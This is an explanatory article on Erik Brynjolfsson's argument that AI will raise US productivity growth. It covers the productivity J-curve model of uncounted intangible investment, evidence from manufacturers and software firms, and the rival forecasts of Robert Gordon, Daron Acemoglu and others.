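# Erik Brynjolfsson on AI and productivity growth: the productivity J-curve, his forecasts and his bet with Robert Gordon

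## The productivity puzzle and Brynjolfsson's answer to it

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will substantially raise productivity growth in the United States, and that official statistics will understate the gain at first and overstate it later. In February 2026 he said the gain had become visible. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that US productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the past decade's average of 1.4 percent. He described the economy as moving from an "investment phase", in which firms spend heavily to reorganize around AI, to a "harvest phase", in which the spending pays off. He cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

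Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Stanford HAI's *Erik Brynjolfsson* notes that he was among the first researchers to measure what information technology contributes to productivity. He also has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder and co-chair of Workhelix, a company that advises businesses on where to use AI. *Workhelix*, a page by the investor AI Fund, lists his frequent co-author Daniel Rock as another founder. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* pointed out his stake in the company when it reported his claim about 2025.

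### The terms of the debate

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that bakes 1,000 loaves in 100 hours of work has a labor productivity of ten loaves an hour. If it bakes 1,030 loaves in 100 hours a year later, its labor productivity has grown by 3 percent.

Some of that growth may come simply from more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain. If the bakery buys another oven and output rises by exactly what an oven normally adds, labor productivity rises and TFP stays put. If the bakers rearrange their shifts and get more bread from the same ovens and hours, both rise. In the simplest version of the accounting,

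$$g_{Y/L} = g_A + \alpha \, g_{K/L}$$

where $g_{Y/L}$ is growth in labor productivity, $g_A$ is TFP growth, $g_{K/L}$ is growth in capital per hour worked and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. With $\alpha$ at one third, 3 percent more capital per hour adds one percentage point to labor productivity. Economists find TFP by subtraction, so it also collects whatever they failed to count among the inputs and outputs. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956.

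A general purpose technology is one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The steam engine was first used to pump water out of coal mines, and later made railroads and steamships possible. Railroads then led to standard time, which they needed for their schedules. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI appears to have all three characteristics, though they find its effect on aggregate productivity small so far.

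Intangible capital consists of lasting assets without physical form, such as redesigned processes, staff skills and new business models. A hospital might buy scheduling software and then spend far more on retraining nurses and rewriting its admission procedures. The new procedures may be worth more than the software, but they probably won't appear on the hospital's balance sheet.

Task exposure is a score for how far AI could do or speed up the tasks in a job, whether or not anyone uses it for them. In the McKinsey interview *Technology alone is never enough for true productivity*, Brynjolfsson described the idea as breaking a company into occupations, then each occupation into its tasks. A paralegal who mostly reviews documents and drafts letters would score high, while a roofer would score low.

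### The slowdown

US labor productivity grew about 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and about 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. Output per hour doubles in about 25 years at the faster rate and about 54 years at the slower one.

The best-known statement of the puzzle is *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019), which first circulated in 2017. They note that productivity growth slowed in 28 of 29 other developed countries as well as in the United States. The recession of 2008–09 does not explain this, they argue, because 28 of the 30 countries still show a slowdown when those two years are left out. In *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) calculated that US gross domestic product (GDP) would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019 if productivity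 had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate.

AI improved quickly over the same years. On ImageNet, a collection of more than ten million labeled photographs, the error rate of the best image-recognition programs fell from over 30 percent in 2010 to 2.2 percent in 2017. The human error rate is about 5 percent. Economists had seen a similar mismatch before. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

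### Four explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues weigh four explanations: false hopes, mismeasurement, redistribution and implementation lags.

The "false hopes" explanation is that the technology is simply less important than its admirers think. Past failed predictions lend this some support. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors respond by estimating how much two uses of AI could raise productivity. The United States had 3.5 million commercial drivers in 2016, out of 122 million private-sector workers. If self-driving vehicles cut the number of drivers to 1.5 million, 120 million workers could produce what 122 million had produced before, and labor productivity would be 1.7 percent higher. Spread over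 ten years, that would add 0.17 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Automating 60 percent of the work of 2.2 million call-center staff would add about another 0.1 points a year.

A few existing technologies could therefore matter, but together the two examples would close less than a fifth of the gap between 1.3 and 2.8 percent, and only if firms deployed the technology on that scale. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors regard them as a small fraction of AI's possible uses, and cite an estimate by James Manyika and colleagues that existing technology could automate about 45 percent of the activities people are paid to do. They also point out that knowledgeable investors are betting on AI, but this is weaker evidence because the question is whether investors' hopes are justified.

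If the problem is mismeasurement, the gains are already here and the statistics miss them. People spend hours a day on search engines, social networks and free media that add little to GDP. The difficulty is that GDP has always missed a great deal, including much of the benefit of radio and antibiotics. A constant blind spot leaves the growth rate unchanged, so the omissions would have had to become much worse after 2004. Several studies with different methods and data found that mismeasurement was not the main cause. By 2020 Brynjolfsson had softened a little on this: he, Benzell and Rock thought free digital goods explained a meaningful part of the shortfall, though not all of it. (His own theory, the productivity J-curve, also relies on a measurement error, but there the missing item is firms' investment in intangible capital.)

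The redistribution explanation, the least familiar of the four, is that AI does yield gains, but a few firms capture them and rivals waste resources fighting over them. Two of the most profitable early uses of AI were targeting online advertisements and automated trading, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. The productivity gap between leading and average firms in the same industry has also widened. But an unequal division of gains does not show that they were wasted, and the waste would have to be enormous to cancel the benefits for the whole economy.

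Brynjolfsson and his coauthors favor implementation lags, mainly because with lags, both the optimism about AI and the weak productivity figures can be correct. They argue that the economy needs time to accumulate enough of the new equipment to affect overall productivity, and that firms need time to discover, build and learn to use everything that has to go with it. The delay is longer when firms eventually have to reorganize more.

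That makes the lag explanation hard to refute, because a lag would also produce the slow growth that counts as evidence for false hopes. In 2020 Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock conceded something close to this, writing that the case for the early-stage ideas of the time would be difficult to falsify for the next few decades.

The authors then argue that slow growth in one decade does not predict slow growth in the next. Using US data from 1948 to 2016, they regressed average labor productivity growth over ten years on the average for the previous ten. An extra percentage point of growth in one decade was associated with less than a tenth of a point more in the next, and the earlier decade's growth explained under 1 percent of the variation (an R² of 0.009). They observe that nobody looking only at productivity data would have foreseen the slump of the 1970s or the boom of the 1990s.

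I would not lean on the regression too hard.

The fifty observations come from fewer than seventy years of data, so the ten-year windows overlap heavily, and the standard error is twice the estimate. Data like these could easily fail to reveal a moderate link between productivity growth in one decade and the next. The result weakens forecasts that simply extend the recent trend, but it gives no reason to expect a boom.

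### Electricity and computers

At least half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, about thirty years after the shift to alternating current began. The factories that adopted it gained little at first. In Lindsey's collection *Understanding the Growth Slowdown* (2015), Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee explain why. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one central shaft through belts and gears, so engineers packed the machines around the engine on several floors, with those that needed the most power closest to it. When electricity came, engineers bought one large motor and put it where the steam engine had stood.

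The productivity gain came roughly thirty years later, once a new generation of managers had given each machine its own small motor. Machines could then stand wherever the flow of materials required, in long single-story buildings, and productivity on the resulting assembly lines doubled or even tripled. Electric motors were no longer new by then, but factories had lacked this layout, which is a form of intangible capital.

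Computers followed a similar course. They reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5 percent, in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. Solow made his remark at about that time. Firms then had to reorganize. In a study of individual companies, Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that the benefits of computer investment grew for about seven years before peaking. Companies that installed large planning systems typically spent several times as much on training and process redesign as on the hardware and software. Online shopping, which enthusiasts in the late 1990s expected to transform retail, made up 0.2 percent of retail sales in 1999 and took two decades to approach 10 percent.

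Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare the two eras. Each began with about 25 years of slow productivity growth, followed by a decade of fast growth (1915–24 and 1995–2004) and then another slowdown. In the earlier era, growth picked up again, to 2.7 percent a year between 1933 and 1940. If the pattern held, AI could bring a second period of fast growth to the computer age.

Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and both are technologies that succeeded. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, had already objected to an earlier version of the comparison in Lindsey's collection. He wrote that much of the upsurge after 1932 was cyclical and reflected the doubling of GDP between 1939 and 1944. The objection has merit, but most of that doubling came after 1940, where the authors' 2.7 percent figure ends. In his own chapter, Gordon also puts labor productivity growth at 2.7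 percent a year from 1928 to 1941. That period starts before the Depression, so its growth rate owes less to a rebound from the Depression's low point.

### Gordon's rival explanation

Gordon, the leading skeptic in this debate, later made a bet with Brynjolfsson on productivity growth in the 2020s. He thinks economists should ask why growth was so fast in the fifty years before about 1970, rather than why it slowed afterward.

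Gordon argues that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century led to changes that a country can make only once, and that growth slows when those changes are complete. Between 1870 and 1940, American homes acquired electricity, gas, telephones, running water and sewer connections, and motor vehicles replaced horses. Air conditioning, commercial flight and the interstate highways completed the changes after the Second World War.

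Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, gives the figures for the whole economy, choosing start and end points with similar unemployment so that booms and slumps do not distort them:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 2.82 |
| 1970–2006 | 1.75 |
| 2006–2016 | 0.97 |

Gordon's case rests mainly on the years after 1970. They brought the personal computer, the bar-code scanner, the cash machine, e-commerce, the web and free information on almost anything, yet productivity growth stayed far below its mid-century rate except for about a decade around 2000. An optimist about AI therefore has to show that it will raise output per hour more than all of those did together. Gordon also doesn't accept that free digital services make up for the weak recent figures, because GDP missed even larger gains in the past.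 Henry Ford cut the price of the Model T from $900 in 1910 to $265 in 1923 while improving the car, but the consumer price index did not include automobiles until 1935.

Gordon's 2014 forecast, reprinted in Lindsey's collection, assumes that technology will keep advancing at the pace of the previous four decades. Much of its pessimism is about income per person, which he expects an aging population, stalled education, inequality and government debt to hold down. On productivity itself, he claims only that he sees no sign of a speedup. Research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues lends him some support, since it finds that each new advance in computer chips, crops and drugs takes more researchers than the last.

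Gordon's forecasting record is mixed, and he erred by being too optimistic. In *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* (2010), he used precedents from the previous seven, twenty and 116 years to predict that output per hour would grow by 1.7 percent a year over 2007–2027. Actual growth over 2006–2016 was little more than half that. The shortfall is consistent with Gordon's thesis, but it also supports Brynjolfsson's point that past growth is a poor guide to future growth.

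Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, called the effect of robots and AI evolutionary rather than revolutionary, with machines replacing workers slowly and in a minority of industries. He wrote that more than four years before ChatGPT, but the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) has since made a similar case about current AI. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, he argues that the United States would be lucky if AI matched even the short burst of growth that computers produced.

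Slow growth between 2005 and 2016 fits Gordon's and Brynjolfsson's accounts equally well, but they disagree about what AI is. If AI only extends a computer revolution that has already matured, it is natural to expect slow growth to continue, as Gordon does. If AI is a new general purpose technology, the slow years may have been the start of another long reorganization, when part of what firms produced was intangible capital that was not counted in the statistics.

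## How the productivity J-curve works

If firms were building uncounted assets during the slow years, official productivity figures for those years were too low. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson modeled this error and estimated its size in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018). The productivity J-curve is the path of this error as a general purpose technology spreads. Measured TFP growth is at first lower than true TFP growth and later higher, so a graph of measured minus true growth dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

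The J-curve differs from a plain adoption lag, in which the gains themselves arrive late and the statistics may record them correctly. In a lecture also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) presents lags as the three economists' earlier explanation and calls the J-curve a "(mis-)measurement phenomenon". The J-curve also differs from the complaint that GDP misses free digital goods, because nothing later reverses that omission. In the J-curve, the missing item is an asset that a firm builds for its own use and that later helps produce goods that GDP does include.

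### A worked example

Suppose ten workers make 100 units a year. In the second year, two of them stop producing to redesign the work, while the other eight make 80 units. The redesign is an asset worth 20 units, but statisticians don't record it. In the third year, all ten use the new methods and make 120 units.

| Year | Measured output | Uncounted asset built | True output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
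| 2 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

Measured output per worker falls by 20 percent and then jumps by 50 percent, while true output per worker stays flat and then rises by 20 percent.

Part of that last rise is not TFP growth either. The new methods are a form of capital, and capital earns a return. If the return is 5 units a year, then 5 of the 20 extra units come from this uncounted capital, and TFP has grown by only 15 percent. Official accounts that count only the ten workers as input would put TFP growth at the full 50 percent.

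The mistake about the asset's return affects only TFP. Labor productivity counts output from every source, so it correctly includes that return. Brynjolfsson's bet with Gordon is about labor productivity, so the relevant effects are the missing output in the second year and the rebound in the third.

The accounts omit the 20 units in a single year, but they attribute 5 units too many to TFP in every year that the asset lasts. Over a long enough period, these errors should offset each other, so the measured level of TFP should be about right.

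If the firm had built nothing and waited a year before copying someone else's methods, its output would have been 100, 100 and then 120. The official figures would have been correct, and the firm would be an example of a simple lag.

### The equation

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors add intangible capital to standard growth accounting twice, as something firms produce and as something they use. With the terms rearranged, their result is

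$$g_{A^*} - g_A = \eta\,(g_I - g_A) - s_U\,g_U$$

- $g_{A^*}$ is true TFP growth and $g_A$ is official TFP growth, so a positive result means that the official figure is too low.
- $\eta$ is the share of unmeasured investment in total output, where total output includes that investment.
- $g_I$ is the growth rate of unmeasured investment.
- $s_U$ is the share of total output that goes as income to the existing stock of intangible capital.
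- $g_U$ is the growth rate of that stock.

The $g_A$ inside the bracket is a small correction. Without it, the error is unmeasured investment's share of output times the growth of that investment, minus the intangible stock's share of income times the growth of that stock.

An invented example shows why the sign flips. Suppose that early on, unmeasured investment is 4 percent of output and grows by 40 percent a year, while official TFP grows by 1 percent. The investment term is 0.04 × (40 − 1), or about 1.6 percentage points. The stock is still small, earning 2 percent of income and growing by 35 percent a year, so the stock term is about 0.7 points. The difference between the terms means official TFP growth is about 0.9 points too low.

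Some years later, investment is 5 percent of output but grows by only 3 percent a year, so its term shrinks to 0.1 points. The stock is still growing, because firms add more to it each year than wears out. If the stock earns 5 percent of income and grows by 10 percent, its term is 0.5 points, and official growth is 0.4 points too high. This can happen while investment is still rising, as long as its growth has slowed enough.

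The J shape comes from the economic argument that firms must build intangible capital before they can use it, so investment outpaces the stock at first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not mathematically imply any general pattern over time.

For their estimates they use a simpler version. Nobody observes the intangible stock, so they assume that it grows as fast as measured capital. They also correct for the common practice of treating all income that does not go to labor as a payment to measured capital. This leaves

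$$g_{A^*} = (1-\eta)\,g_A + \eta\,(g_I - g_K)$$

where $g_K$ is the growth rate of the capital stock. Official data supply most of the ingredients, including the growth of software and hardware investment, which stands in for $g_I$. To find $\eta$, the authors need to know how many dollars of hidden investment accompany each recorded dollar.

### Inferring hidden assets from stock prices

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors estimate the value of intangible assets from stock prices. If investors price a firm correctly, its market value should reflect everything it owns, including assets missing from its balance sheet. Suppose a company buys computers for $1 million and trains its staff to use them, and its market value rises by $3 million. They would attribute the extra $2 million to the training and any other intangibles that came with the computers. The ratio of market value to the cost of recorded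 assets, which is 3 in this example, is called Tobin's q, after the economist James Tobin.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to research and development (R&D), using about 268,000 annual observations of listed US companies from 1962 to 2017. A dollar of total recorded assets was associated with about $1.02 of market value, and a dollar of accumulated R&D with $2.73. When they compared each company with itself over time, the R&D figure fell to $2.16, which implies a little over a dollar of hidden assets for each dollar of R&D.

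Hardware and software matter far more for the result, but the authors had no comparable company data on them, so they assumed that each dollar of recorded investment goes with $10 of market value, $9 of it from intangibles. This assumption rests mainly on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, which estimated the figure at about $12, with a standard error of $4 and so a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly $4 to $20. The authors therefore repeated the calculation with multipliers of 5, 3 and 2.

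### How large the error was

With a multiplier of 10 for hardware and software, adjusted TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), the journal version, reports the same figure for 2017. Software accounts for about 12.4 percentage points of that gap and hardware for about 3.2.

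R&D also involves large intangibles, but adjusting for them lowers TFP by only 1.6 percent. Companies have invested in R&D at a steady rate for decades, so the uncounted output and the uncounted input nearly cancel out. The theory therefore predicts a J-curve only where intangible investment surges.

Software investment surged, causing official figures to understate total factor productivity growth by as much as 1.25 percentage points a year in the late 1990s, almost nothing around 2010, and 0.3 points at the end of 2016. Hardware investment slowed earlier, which caused official figures to slightly overstate productivity growth by the end of the period.

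None of this explains why productivity growth slowed after 2004. The adjustment makes the slowdown larger:

| Period | Official TFP growth, percent a year | Adjusted TFP growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63 | 2.20 |
| 2005–2017 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Slowdown, percentage points | 1.23 | 1.49 |

Official figures missed 0.57 percentage points of growth a year before the slowdown and only 0.31 points after it. The missing output adds up to trillions of dollars, but, as Syverson points out, the error would have had to grow after 2004 to explain the slowdown. Hidden investment could explain more of the slowdown if each dollar of software had come with more intangible investment after 2004 than before, but the estimates assume a constant ratio. By these estimates, the slowdown that prompted the 2017 paradox paper needs some other explanation, such as a real lag before new technology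 raises productivity.

The same paper asks whether hidden AI investment was already lowering measured growth. US GDP grew 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, and 0.55 percent of 2017 GDP is $107 billion. Companies had invested an estimated $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016. To account for the $107 billion, each of those dollars would have needed to bring $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment, which the paper calls "not implausible" given the multipliers found for computers.

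That calculation works for a single year at most. To keep growth down by 0.55 points year after year, the missing amount would have to rise by about $107 billion annually. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors accept that AI investment before 2017 was too small to explain much, and they describe AI's effect as small but growing. In 2022 Syverson still thought that AI intangibles "might just now" be large enough to matter.

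### Evidence from factories

National estimates of this kind depend heavily on one assumed multiplier. Data on individual firms can show more directly whether those that adopt AI go through a dip. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that Brynjolfsson co-wrote, uses Census Bureau surveys of US manufacturers. The surveys cover AI from before ChatGPT, such as machine vision for quality control and software that predicts equipment failures. Only 22.8 percent of plants used any AI in 2021, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

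The working paper scores each plant or firm on how many kinds of AI it uses. Among roughly 28,500 plants in 2021, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity (TFP), after controls for size, industry, management practices and other technology. Among about 55,000 firms, each compared with itself between 2012 and 2017, the corresponding loss was about 2 percent.

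A third estimate, based on plant managers' answers about what had kept them from adopting AI, is much larger, at 44 percent. Plants that did not name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier used more AI, and the method assumes that this expertise affects productivity only through AI use. The estimate applies to the roughly 3 percent of plants whose adoption depended on having the expertise, and McElheran and colleagues warn against treating it as typical. The abstract of the Census Bureau's version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve, but the December 2025 abstract does not use that phrase.

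Another possibility is that low productivity came first, and struggling plants then turned to AI. The 2026 companion paper finds that prior productivity did not predict AI use, but one of the working paper's tests shows a weak link between low productivity in 2019 and higher AI use in 2021. This is less of a concern when each firm is compared with itself over time, because that removes lasting differences between firms.

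Evidence for the upward part of the J is thinner. Among firms that survived from 2017 to 2021, those with a higher AI score in 2017 grew faster, by 0.8 percent in employment, 0.5 percent in revenue and 0.3 percent in labor productivity. The productivity gain recovers roughly one sixth of the earlier loss of about 2 percent. Younger firms did better. The authors expect the growth figures to be somewhat too favorable, partly because they leave out firms that failed.

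McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses to costly adjustment, "not just mismeasurement". Plants with more AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people, according to the method that produced their 44 percent figure. At plants more than 25 years old, roughly half of the TFP loss came from dropping management practices that had worked, such as having frontline workers review performance figures. These practices are a form of intangible capital, which the plants were losing while they tried to build another kind.

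In the worked example, this would be like the eight remaining workers making only 70 units because the redesign kept interrupting them. The ten missing units are a real loss, whereas the J-curve's 20 units are output that exists but isn't counted. The original paper doesn't separate the two cleanly, because it allows adjustment costs to count as a kind of intangible asset. The factory data show that a dip occurs, but they cannot show how much of it is hidden investment.

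### Evidence from software firms

Chatbots and coding agents came after those surveys. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using data from a company that tracks the work of engineering teams. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just started using the tools with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them. This comparison is valid if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tools.

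Coding agents, which carry out longer tasks semi-autonomously, increased lines of code written by 30 percent and code submissions by 23 percent. But when Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and projects that firms completed, they found only a small increase that they could not distinguish from zero. Their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 percent.

Code review, in which other engineers normally check new code before it goes into a product, held back output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of submissions needed revision. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* similarly finds that gains shrank at later stages of work among more than 100,000 developers. Three generations of AI tools together increased saved code changes by 180 percent, but increased projects by only 50 percent and output at a still later stage by 30 percent.

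This fits Brynjolfsson's view that firms must reorganize around a technology before it raises productivity, since a firm that speeds up coding but doesn't change how it reviews code has changed only part of its production process. It is weaker evidence for the J-curve itself, because an engineer who spends an extra hour correcting machine-written code has not necessarily built an asset. The J-curve would apply only if some of these firms were developing better ways to review code and their output jumped once they finished.

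### Monopoly profits, bubbles and failed technologies

The market-value method assumes perfect competition and correctly priced shares. A software company whose customers can't easily switch may be worth ten times its recorded assets because it can charge high prices, and the method would count its monopoly profits as intangible capital. In a stock bubble, the method would also count the overpricing of shares as intangible capital.

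Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the market values each dollar of ordinary assets at almost exactly one dollar, as an efficient market should. They also argue that share prices look ahead, so investors should allow for delays correctly on average. This reply is useful against the objection that there was a general bubble, which would have inflated the value of ordinary assets too. It is less useful against objections about monopoly profits or a bubble confined to technology companies, because either could raise the value attached to R&D and software alone. The R&D figure also varied substantially from year to year. Readers who distrust the multiplier of 10 can use the paper's lower ones, but a multiplier of 2 implies $1 of intangibles per dollar of software instead of $9, which removes most of the adjustment.

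A failed technology also produces a dip. If the two workers in the example spend their year on a redesign that turns out to be useless, measured output is still 80 units, and the accounts look the same as they would before a boom. To tell the cases apart, Brynjolfsson and his coauthors propose that a technology is not a general purpose technology at that time if investment in it does not generate economically significant intangibles. But they detect intangibles through market values, so if investors overvalued AI, it would pass the test even if it were failing.

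The theory also sets no deadline for productivity gains to appear. Electricity took about thirty years to raise factory productivity. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that, measured by the level of TFP, software was still in the investment phase in 2017, more than two decades after its J-curve began. A defender can explain any number of years of slow growth by saying that the investment phase is not over. Brynjolfsson's 2026 claim that the harvest phase has begun makes the theory easier to test because it supplies a date.

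The equation suggests that once AI-related investment stops growing quickly, the intangible stock should lift measured TFP growth above true growth. If investment leveled off and measured TFP growth stayed weak for years, the supposed intangible assets were probably worth little. A productivity boom while AI investment is still accelerating would not be the later gain that the model describes, because official figures should still understate productivity growth at that stage.

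Data from individual firms could provide an answer sooner. The manufacturers that adopted AI by 2017 had made up only a small part of their losses by 2021. If the survivors still have not overtaken similar firms without AI several years later, they will have had the J-curve's initial dip in productivity but not its later rise.

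## From gains on single tasks to a forecast for the whole economy

The J-curve concerns when a gain appears in the statistics and gives no estimate of how large the gain from AI will be. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek offered an estimate in *Machines of mind* (2023), less than six months after the release of ChatGPT. They argue that AI will make knowledge workers more productive and speed up innovation, and that official statistics will capture only part of the result.

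### The arithmetic of the 2023 forecast

More productive knowledge workers produce a level effect, a one-time rise in output per hour. To size it, the essay uses Hulten's theorem, a result in growth theory. In competitive markets, a productivity gain in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the gain multiplied by that part's share of the economy. The authors suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive on average, and that cognitive work makes up about 60 percent of the economy's value added:

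$$0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.18$$

Output per hour would end up 18 percent higher after "a decade or two". That range matters a great deal, because 18 percent adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth over ten years but only 0.8 points over twenty. Growth then returns to its old rate. (The multiplication is an approximation. If the economy needed cognitive and other work in fixed proportions, the gain would be about 16 percent.)

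The growth effect comes from the people who do research and bring new ideas into firms. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year and AI makes these people 20 percent more productive, the growth rate rises by a fifth, to 2.4 percent. After ten years the economy would be about 4 percent larger than otherwise (the essay's figure is 5 percent), and the gap would keep growing.

A twenty-year projection in the essay combines the two effects. Its assumptions imply these totals:

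| Projection | Rise in output per hour after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Baseline growth of 1.5 percent a year | 35 percent |
| Baseline plus the 18 percent level effect | 59 percent |
| Both, plus one percentage point of extra growth each year | 93 percent |

The last row assumes a much bigger growth effect than the worked example does. Raising a 1.5 percent growth rate by a fifth adds 0.3 percentage points, which would bring the total to 69 percent. To add a full percentage point by the same reasoning, AI would have to make innovators about two-thirds more productive. The essay gives no evidence for a figure that high.

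The authors also expect the faster growth to last "in perpetuity", which requires that growth stay proportional to research effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found evidence against this. If each new advance keeps taking more researchers than the last, a one-time improvement in researchers' productivity raises growth only temporarily, which is another level effect. Growth would stay higher only if AI kept making researchers more productive year after year. The authors mention that AI might speed up its own improvement, but they don't include this in their numbers.

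National accountants sometimes assume that the output of knowledge work is proportional to the hours worked, so their statistics cannot show growth in its productivity. If an economist uses AI to write better analyses in the same hours, the improvement may add nothing to GDP. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek call this "silent productivity growth". Unlike the J-curve's hidden investment, it does not cause productivity growth to be overstated later.

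They present the 30 and 20 percent figures as examples and stress the uncertainty. Elsewhere in the essay, they call Goldman Sachs's estimate that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent reasonable. That estimate is well under half of their own 18 percent.

### The customer-support study

The best field evidence the essay had for the 30 percent figure came from a call center. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that sells business software. The company gave them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. During live chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could edit or ignore. Agents got the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

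Access to the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15 percent on average and by 30 percent among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The likely reason for these differences is that the tool passed on habits the best agents already had. Newer agents also seem to have learned from the tool, since they kept part of their gain when software outages stopped its suggestions.

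The study is strong evidence that AI can raise output per hour in a real workplace, but weaker evidence for a 30 percent gain across all cognitive work, because only the novices gained that much. Using the study's average gain instead of 30 percent gives a level effect of 9 percent. Other early studies cited in the essay found larger gains on narrower tasks, with programmers and writers finishing some in half the time.

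A single occupation is also a small part of the economy. Call-center staff make up less than 2 percent of private-sector workers, so a 15 percent gain for all of them would raise total output by about 0.3 percent. To make a national forecast, economists need to know how many other tasks AI can help with.

### Scoring tasks

Exposure scores are an attempt to answer that. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) produced an early set, called "suitability for machine learning", in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*. They used O*NET, a US database that breaks 964 occupations into 18,156 tasks and links these to 2,069 more general work activities. People on a crowdsourcing site rated each activity against 23 statements, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A task scores higher if, for example, its results can be measured well enough for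 a machine to learn from them.

The average score was about 3.5. Single tasks ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, but whole occupations ranged only from 2.8 (massage therapists) to 3.9 (concierges and mechanical drafters), because most jobs mix suitable tasks with unsuitable ones. Few if any occupations consisted entirely of suitable tasks. Scores had almost no relation to wages.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock concluded that firms would have to redesign jobs to benefit from AI. Suppose a paralegal spends half the day reviewing documents and half talking to clients, and software can now review documents for free. If the firm keeps the job as it is, the paralegal still spends half the day on work the software could do. The firm gains only when it leaves the reviewing to the software and gives the paralegal more clients.

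The scores measure only technical feasibility, not cost, law or custom, and they describe machine learning as it stood in 2018. *Machines of mind* cites a newer study of language models by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. It estimated that these models could affect 80 percent of US workers in some way, and that up to 49 percent of workers could eventually have half or more of their tasks done by AI.

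### One formula and a tenfold disagreement

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published a much lower forecast than Brynjolfsson's. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own inputs into the same formula and got a result ten times as high as Acemoglu's. The formula is

$$\text{TFP gain} = E \times P \times S \times L$$

where $E$ is the share of GDP that comes from exposed tasks, $P$ is the share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate, $S$ is the average saving in labor cost, and $L$ is labor's share of value added in such tasks. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs:

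| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

The first two inputs cause most of the gap. If Acemoglu adopted Aghion and Bunel's values for those two and kept his own for the rest, his forecast would rise from 0.66 to 4.3 percent. If he changed only his view of profitability, it would rise to at most 2.9 percent, the gain if firms automated every task he counts as exposed.

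These figures are for TFP, and labor productivity would rise by more, because firms add equipment when production becomes more efficient. If capital eventually grows in line with output and earns a third of income, labor productivity rises one and a half times as much as TFP. It would then rise by about 1 percent on Acemoglu's estimate and 10 percent on Aghion and Bunel's, compared with 18 percent in *Machines of mind*.

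The 2023 essay has no separate term for the share of tasks that firms find profitable to automate. Its 30 percent gain is an average over all cognitive workers, including those who never use AI. If AI helped with only half of cognitive work, it would have to raise productivity in that half by 60 percent to produce the same average. If the share were 23 percent, as in Acemoglu's estimate, the gain would have to be 130 percent.

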